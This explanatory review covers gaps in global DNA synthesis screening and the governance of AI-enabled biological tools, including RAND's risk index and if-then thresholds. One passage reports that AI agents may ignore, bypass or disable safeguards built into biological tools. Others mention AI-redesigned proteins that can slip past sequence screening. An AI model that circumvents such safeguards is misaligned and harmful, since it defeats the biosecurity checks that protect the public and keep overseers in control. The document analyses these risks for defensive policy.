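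The last reason uneven screening matters is that AI tools can now propose proteins with unfamiliar sequences that may still do the same job as known ones. Most screening measures how closely an order resembles known threats, so it could miss these sequences. A function-based check tries to estimate what a sequence would do, for example whether the protein it encodes would act as a toxin, even if it resembles nothing in the database. Providers with technical teams can update their software in response, while those without fall further behind.

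The evidence on this threat is mixed. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports tests of four screening programs that developers had recently patched against AI-redesigned proteins. Two robustly detected even short fragments without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. IFP adds that a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way did not reliably keep their function in the laboratory. Function-based checks are not yet ready to replace sequence-based screening. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues, 2026) notes that few providers use them routinely and that they need more validation. AI is the least urgent of the four problems for a country where nobody screens, since an attacker there has no check to evade.

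### One company's route along the spectrum

The paper proposes treating screening as a spectrum of practices rather than something a provider either does or doesn't do. The spectrum is easiest to follow through the example of an imaginary company with ten employees in a country that has no screening rules.

The company begins by running every order through free software that compares it with an up-to-date set of high-risk sequences. It adds simple customer checks, such as a verified institutional email address, an affiliation, a plausible delivery address and a short list of warning signs. It keeps its order and screening logs for a fixed period, names one employee as the biosecurity contact and writes down what staff should do when the software flags an order. Zakaria and colleagues count it as progress when staff escalate a suspicious order instead of filling it or silently rejecting it,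 which leaves the buyer free to try elsewhere.

Next, the company aligns its terms and record formats with recognised standards, most obviously ISO 20688-2. This 2024 standard was the first to set globally negotiated requirements for screening orders, though it binds no country. Later steps take more expertise. Staff consider what a flagged sequence would do and how it fits into the customer's whole design. For riskier orders, they also check licences and contact the biosafety officer at the customer's institution. The company takes part in proficiency tests, shares anonymised data about rejected orders and updates its software as AI design tools improve.

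In the final stage, the government does most of the work. It connects screening to export controls and official reporting channels, directs public money to providers that screen, and eventually makes screening a legal duty with proportionate penalties. Under the proposal, enforcement comes after companies have had a realistic way to start screening, and one sign of success is that small providers stay in the regulated market.

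The paper acknowledges that the spectrum is a concept not yet tested in a pilot or case study. The spectrum also has no timetable. A company could install the free software, describe itself as participating and stop there, and the paper does not specify when a government should stop waiting for it to do more.

### Keeping the first step low

The authors' main warning concerns what they call policy leapfrogging. Experts in rich countries now write guidance about AI-designed sequences and function-based checks. If governments make such advanced practice a condition of entry, providers that have never screened may give up on the whole idea. The paper proposes four mechanisms to make starting easier:

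- **Pilot projects.** Governments and companies in emerging markets jointly test what minimal screening looks like locally, without waiting for countries to harmonise their laws.
- **Practical guidance.** Providers receive checklists, templates and model procedures in plain language.
- **Shared infrastructure.** International consortia develop common definitions, reference data and tests, so that each company doesn't have to build its own.
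- **Incentives.** Funders and public buyers recognise basic participation, which offsets some of the advantage of firms that don't screen.

Funders have the most direct influence because they can act before any legislature does. The OECD and the World Health Organization would serve as neutral conveners, helping governments with very different systems agree on a baseline, but neither could compel a provider to screen. The WHO has the wider reach, since the OECD's members are mostly rich countries.

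Two of the paper's authors have a stake in its advice. Peresson works for IBBIS and Engel for SecureDNA, and both organisations offer screening software. The paper relies on IBBIS's map, presents IBBIS's software as a solution and recommends a consortium that IBBIS runs. The software is free, so the advice is hardly a sales pitch, but both organisations would become more important if governments followed it.

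The new American policy will test the warning about entry conditions, because it sets strict requirements for anyone who wants to sell to federally funded laboratories. Mehta and Hopkins expect such rules to spread screening abroad. American buyers account for 30–40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers won't want to lose them. IFP describes a German provider that adopted a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. That incentive works on exporters, but the imaginary ten-person company sells to local universities and has no American customers to lose, so it would still need the pilots and templates.

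A basic screening tier risks becoming the standard. In 2009, two large manufacturers proposed faster, cheaper screening without human experts. According to Epstein and colleagues, critics considered it less effective than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. A basic tier needs similar critics, or established providers may use it as an excuse to do less.

### How much does basic screening by many achieve?

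Zakaria and colleagues write that the least stringent providers limit the protection everyone gets, but also that gradual improvement by many providers meaningfully reduces risk. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the first were strictly true, protection would not improve until the last provider joined in.

The IFP essay rejects the weakest-link view, arguing that an attacker who can't tell which companies screen risks being reported to the police with every order. Its authors worked with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande on a model that follows an attacker through deterrence, choice of provider, detection and possible further attempts. In their model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieved almost nothing, but the benefits rose rapidly once coverage passed 50–60%. They set a target of 80% by 2030, but concede that nothing special happens at exactly that number.

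The earlier toy example, in which a buyer tries three random providers, can also account for how well providers screen. The chance that a single attempt fails is then the share of providers that screen multiplied by the chance that their screening works.

| Situation | Attempt fails | Three attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of providers screen, 90% effective | 9% | Less than 0.1% |
| 80% screen, 50% effective | 40% | 6% |
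| 80% screen, 90% effective | 72% | 37% |

Basic screening by many companies is far better than excellent screening by a few, but it offers little protection against a buyer who keeps trying. If every refusal led to a report that ended the buyer's attempts, the second column would apply however persistent the buyer was. Protection from basic screening would then rise from 6% to 40%, slightly more than better software would achieve alone. No real system reports that reliably, but the comparison suggests that record-keeping and escalation deserve more attention than their modest place on the spectrum implies. A company can't provide them alone, because a country without a policy may have no authority to receive its report.

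IFP's own analogy also supports investigation at least as much as it supports a coverage target. After American cities adopted hidden tracking devices for cars, thefts fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one. That seems inconsistent with the essay's finding that patchy screening achieves almost nothing. The trackers worked at such low coverage because they led the police to the thieves.

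The 80% estimate has other weaknesses. The published curve covers only gene-length DNA ordered by mail, but the target includes every company that sells synthetic DNA or benchtop machines. The estimate also depends on assumptions about deterrence and policing for which there is little evidence. In red-team exercises, even some companies committed to screening have failed to stop orders they should have questioned.

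The two papers also disagree about whether to publicise which providers screen. Zakaria and colleagues want funders to recognise providers that do, and suggest certification. The IFP paper opposes public lists, because a list of companies that screen also reveals which ones don't. Researchers who must buy from certified suppliers have to know who those suppliers are, so some disclosure is unavoidable. Legally requiring every provider to screen would largely remove the conflict, which is a good argument for treating voluntary participation as temporary.

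By IFP's count, China has 33% of the companies that sell gene-length DNA, the United States 25% and the EU 11%. If every provider outside China screened and none inside did, coverage would be only 67%. Some large Chinese companies, including BGI, already belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and attest that they screen, but China has no national guidance. The asymmetries paper's example of an isolated provider is in sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. Helping such companies is fair and prevents future gaps, but reaching 80% coverage soon depends much more on the Chinese government.

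### Screening as one layer

Zakaria and colleagues place screening within the Swiss cheese model of layered defence. Each layer has holes, and a threat gets through only where the holes in every layer line up. The other layers include customer checks, export controls, biosafety committees, disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

The Swiss cheese model is most reassuring when safeguards fail independently. IBBIS's mapping of more than 60 countries suggests that they often don't, because places without a policy on DNA synthesis also tend to lack screening by providers. If biosafety committees and export controls are weak in the same places, adding one safeguard there would help less than the model implies. This supports the authors' view that policy and technical capacity have to grow together.

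Kato and colleagues, who work at SynBio4ALL Africa in Kampala, consider screening essential but no longer sufficient alone, given AI design, benchtop machines and unclear legal responsibility when design, manufacture and use happen in different countries. They would assess each setting by its design capability, access to synthesis, strength of governance and clarity of liability, then assign it to one of four tiers. A country with a growing sector and partial screening would get training and clearer expectations. One with advanced laboratories and weak enforcement would move to mandatory screening, audits and duties to report suspicious orders. The framework is as untested as the spectrum, but it covers liability, which the spectrum largely leaves out. Kato and colleagues share the concern about fairness and don't want a high-risk label to become a reason to exclude poorer countries from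 biotechnology.

The clearest gap in the asymmetries paper is benchtop machines, which it mostly leaves aside as a separate problem. The new American policy requires a machine to block any job that verified screening software hasn't authorised. But it applies to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is concerned about the many already in laboratories, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange existing machines but doesn't require it.

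Even the advocates of the 80% target have become more cautious. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), Sentinel Bio's staff welcomed the American policy but wrote that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because of advances in DNA assembly and AI agents. They still expect better tools to keep screening useful, but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped. They are starting work on other points of control, including contract laboratories and stocks of live pathogens.

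## Assessing and governing AI tools for biology

DNA screening starts when someone places an order. By then, the customer may already have used an AI-enabled biological tool, an AI system trained on biological data to predict or design things such as proteins or genomes. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a January webinar talk for the Asia Centre for Health Security, Zakaria (2026) argued that safeguards built for chatbots fit these tools poorly.

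### Why chatbot safeguards don't carry over

Most chatbot safeguards work on language. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, and filters check what users type and what the model writes. But a biological tool often takes in one sequence or structure and returns another, so a filter has no stated purpose to check. The same output could help a vaccine developer or an attacker.

Controls on computing power don't help much either. The most advanced chatbots need large data centres, so governments can slow a rival by restricting chip exports. But many biological tools need only modest computing power and open datasets, and their developers work in dozens of countries with different rules. Many developers also let anyone download and run their tools. Nobody can recall those copies, whereas a company that hosts a chatbot can quickly withdraw it or tighten its filters.

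Developers of biological tools can leave data on pathogens out of training, limit access to vetted researchers or watermark a tool's outputs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of these safeguards still lack thorough testing, and users can remove them from openly released models. The report also cites a survey of 375 biological tools in which only 3% had any safeguard.

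### What an AI agent adds

Many of these tools are hard to use, which has provided some accidental protection. A user has to know which tool suits a task, prepare the input, type commands or write scripts, interpret the output and pass it to the next tool. An AI agent, a general-purpose model that can plan and operate other software, can help with each of these steps or do them itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body for leading AI developers, points out that an agent can increase the risk without advancing biology, simply by reducing the expertise people need to use existing tools. The Forum also expects agents to help experts, who could attempt more ambitious designs.

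Agents may also weaken safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, citing RAND experiments from July 2026, warns that restrictions built into a biological tool are unlikely to be enough by themselves, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It wants developers to add protections to the agent and the systems that run it, and to monitor whole sequences of actions, because each step may look harmless on its own. It lists DNA screening among the safeguards that would still apply if these protections failed.

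### How the Global Risk Index works

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank behind the British screening analysis, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Its authors are Webster, Moulange, Del Castello, Walker, Zakaria and Nelson, so Zakaria is the fifth of six. They wanted a repeatable way to decide which tools deserve closer examination. The method has six steps:

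1. **Define categories.** The team used eight: viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy), protein engineering, small biomolecule design, genetic modification and genome design, pathogen property prediction, immune system modelling and vaccine design, host–pathogen interaction prediction, and experimental design, simulation and automation.
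2. **Search.** A literature search found 890 tools, experts suggested 196 more and a targeted search added 45, for a total of 1,131.
3. **Shortlist.** The team identified 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, then chose 57 that covered a range of tasks, designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.
4. **Describe the landscape.** They recorded when and where developers had released the tools, and which stages of a possible attack the tools could affect.
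5. **Score each tool.** One score covers misuse-relevant capability, meaning how far the tool's functions could help someone cause harm. The other covers maturity and availability, meaning how well developed the tool is and how easily people can get it.
6. **Combine the scores.** A composite score places each tool in one of three bands.

Zakaria's slides don't give the formula for the composite, but the choice of formula can change the ranking. Suppose both scores run from 1 to 5. A very hazardous tool that few people can obtain scores 5 for hazard and 1 for access, while a moderately hazardous one that is fairly easy to obtain scores 3 for each. Adding the scores gives both tools 6, but multiplying them gives the first tool 5 and the second 9. A government that uses the index to set priorities should know how much weight the formula gives to access.

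*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September 2026 review, also ranks biological AI by capability and accessibility, but adds the potential consequences of the biological function affected. It argues that a capability's risk depends on context. It places AI agents that run laboratory work in the high tier because of their autonomy, regardless of how sophisticated any single output is.

### What the index found

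| Band | Recommended response | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| Neither | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

Eight of the 13 red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. It would be too late to limit access to their current versions, but developers could still restrict later ones. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. These 57 came from 24 countries, while the full set of 1,131 tools came from 76.

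The team picked the 57 tools because they were advanced and varied, so the 23% rated red is a poor guide to the share among biological AI tools in general. The index doesn't support applying that percentage to all 1,131 tools, which would give about 260 dangerous ones. More than 13 tools could also merit a red rating, because 310 shortlisted tools never received a score.

Zakaria's talk ended with five recommendations. Governments and researchers should repeat the assessment periodically, examine the priority tools urgently and in more depth, invest in safeguards and oversight, improve future assessments with cost–benefit analysis and threat modelling, and coordinate across borders.

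The call for deeper examination includes red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results from a system. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), is more cautious. Asking a chatbot for dangerous information mostly tests whether it will repeat what people already know, but red-teaming a biological tool could create new knowledge about weapons. Making a new virus to test its virulence would be too dangerous and expensive. GovAI suggests that governments start with recurring assessments based on published literature, which is close to what the index does.

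The two positions can be partly reconciled. Zakaria's slides mention computational assessment as one form of deeper examination, and testers can use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. Such tests are much safer than laboratory trials, but they can't show whether a hazardous design would work.

### The planned Observatory

Because an index of a fast-growing field goes out of date quickly, RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a continuously updated successor, which Zakaria also presented in January. Automated web searches would eventually find new tools in close to real time. A specialised language model would do a preliminary screening based on their technical descriptions, and experts would then review the tools that seemed most important. The public would see summaries and charts, while trusted government users would get detailed assessments and early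 warnings.

RAND also plans a calculator for developers. They would enter a model's characteristics and how they intend to release it, then receive an estimate of its risk and suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND stresses that the result would not be a safety certificate.

The calculator may be the more useful half of the project, because a developer can use it before release, when access restrictions still work. But it depends on developers to answer honestly and to understand how others might misuse their work. There is no record of attacks to calibrate the planned estimate against, so it will probably rest on expert scores like those in the index, even though RAND calls it "calibrated".

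In August 2026, RAND's project page still described the Observatory as under development. Until it opens, the 2025 index remains a snapshot from before agents became as capable as they are now.

### If–then thresholds and the Paris workshop

An early warning from the Observatory would still need a response, a problem that RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative took up at a workshop on 11 February 2025, held alongside the AI Action Summit in Paris. About 25 experts from government, industry and research institutions completed questionnaires beforehand, then discussed risk thresholds, research priorities and cooperation. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) summarises the participants' views rather than presenting its authors' own findings. Zakaria is the third of the seven authors.

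Participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable indicators. A scenario can persuade leaders that a danger is real. The same month, for example, NTI ran an exercise with the Munich Security Conference about a fictional engineered pandemic that kills 60 million people. But officials can't tell from a scenario which change to watch for or when to act.

Workshop participants strongly supported "if–then" thresholds, which tie a concrete trigger to a response agreed in advance. For example, a riverside town might decide that if the water reaches four metres, the police will close the bridge. The town then doesn't have to predict the flood exactly or debate the closure while the water is rising. An equivalent rule for AI might be that if an agent can complete a set of harmless test tasks that normally require a trained biologist, its developer must verify users before giving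 them access to biological tools.

Leading AI companies already use something similar. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind released models with extra safeguards in 2025 under their own threshold frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that their models had reached the dangerous level, but they added the safeguards because they couldn't rule it out, which is much more cautious than waiting for proof.

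Such thresholds are harder to apply to biological tools than to river levels, because two experts may disagree about how hazardous a tool is. If a developer has already released a tool openly, restricting access once it crosses a threshold also won't remove the existing copies. Open tools therefore have to be tested before release, and somebody needs the authority to delay the release.

RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, a shorter account of the workshop, lists eight actions that participants proposed:

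- convene flexible "coalitions of the willing";
- find focal points for cooperation, through bodies such as the World Health Organization and UN institutes;
- strengthen coordination among government agencies and regulators;
- develop international standards, including unified safety frameworks;
- use scenario planning to prepare;
- communicate risks clearly to different audiences;
- invest in risk measurement, assessment tools and safe places to test;
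- adopt a "responsible innovation" approach.

Thresholds depend most on the investment in measurement, because without it no one can specify the conditions that should trigger action. The support for them also came from a small invited group from advanced industrial economies, while developers in 76 countries make the tools. Governments had not settled the matter 20 months later, when Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, still called for clear triggers for action before a crisis.

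### What an expert score can measure

A red rating is a judgement that a tool deserves attention. It doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how many people it would harm. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that warnings rest on limited evidence, since no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, and well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found that the evidence available at the time did not support popular fears, and called for research on the whole chain of steps to an attack, including materials, skills and laboratories. The index partly addresses this objection by mapping where each tool fits in that chain, but it still scores tools one at a time.

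Assessments can overlook that an assistant giving moderate help at every step of an attack can matter more than a tool that is excellent at one. In a hypothetical attack with four independent steps, an attacker with a 10% chance at each has a 0.01% chance of completing all four. A tool that raises the chance at one step to 50% raises the total to 0.05%, which is five times as high but still tiny. An agent that raised the chance at all four steps to 50% would raise the total to about 6%. The example simplifies real attacks, and software helps much less with obtaining materials than with design.

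This is a problem especially for the index's availability score. A capable agent makes a tool that only specialists can operate easier for everyone to use, even though the tool's developer has changed nothing. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants researchers to test agents and biological tools together. Zakaria warned in the same talk that fixed categories miss risks that arise when technologies combine, and this criticism applies to the index's eight categories.

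The index also covers only misuse. The Atlantic Council's *It’s not just misuse* (2026) argues that accidental releases are already a serious vulnerability as AI-enabled research expands. In RAND's cost–benefit analysis of DNA screening, accidents accounted for about half of the baseline risk, so a ranking based on misuse could leave out a large part of the danger.

### The cost of keeping the names secret

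The index does not publish the names of its 57 tools. That decision is easy to defend, because a public list of the 13 red ones, most of them free to download, would show people who want to cause harm which tools to get.

Withholding the tools' names makes the scores hard to check. In *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (April 2026), Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues wanted to find out which American and British rules cover protein engineering, the category with the most tools needing immediate action. Without the names, they had to build a substitute list from a public database. They matched 42 models to American institutions and 11 to British ones, but acknowledge that the list leaves out several influential models.

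They then examined 18 laws, policies and guidelines and found that none created an enforceable check on an AI-generated protein design before someone tries to make it. The paper came out of a weekend hackathon and had no independent legal review, so the finding is provisional. It is plausible, though, because the main American and British screening rules, including the American policy of November 2026, apply when someone buys DNA.

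RAND could show readers whether its scores are reliable without revealing which tools are dangerous. It could have vetted outside experts score a sample of the tools without seeing the original ratings, then publish how often the two sets of scores agreed. The Observatory's restricted dashboards could support this kind of check, but RAND plans to reserve them for governments.

### The 2025 assessment and the evidence since

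In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the US National Academies took a more restrained view of AI tools for biology. They concluded that existing tools could design relatively simple biological molecules but not an entirely new virus, partly because suitable training data did not exist. They also stressed that someone still has to make and test any computer-generated design in a laboratory.

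The conclusion about viruses was soon outdated. In August 2026, *Science* published work in which Stanford researchers used AI to design new viruses and made them in the laboratory. A preprint of what seems to be the same experiment had circulated since September 2025, and Zakaria's January slides already listed such a result among recent leaps in capability.

The viruses are a much smaller step than the headlines suggested. Scientific American reported that they infect only the bacterium *E. coli* and are more than 90% similar to known viruses, and that the AI model's training data contained no viruses that infect plants or animals. Excluding those viruses was an encouraging precaution, but it was largely voluntary, and another developer could choose not to take it. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for building layered defences before the capability becomes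 undeniable. According to Axios, RAND's August report on AI-enabled biological weapons likewise recommended protecting biological tools and datasets. That recommendation fits the 2023 proposal by Zakaria and colleagues to regulate access to data.

The National Academies' point about laboratory work has held up better. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) still described the huge amount of manual work involved as a barrier to anyone who wants a weapon.

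General-purpose AI may be lowering that barrier too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which a 2025 model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Early uplift studies, which compare how people perform with and without AI, found little or no effect, but a later one found that a model without safeguards helped substantially with stand-ins for weapons-related tasks. The samples were small, and much stronger models have come out since.

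The evidence on agents is newer and more consistent. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND study from June, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could manage initial interactions with biological tools, which could lower the expertise users need. That same month, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) introduced *ABC-Bench*, a set of tests for agents, because agents can increasingly do computer-based biology that used to require experienced scientists. Neither study shows that a novice could carry a project through to a working organism. Lee and colleagues recommend testing next whether agents can produce designs with these tools. Those tests would give the Observatory better evidence for its availability scores than a tool's technical description can.
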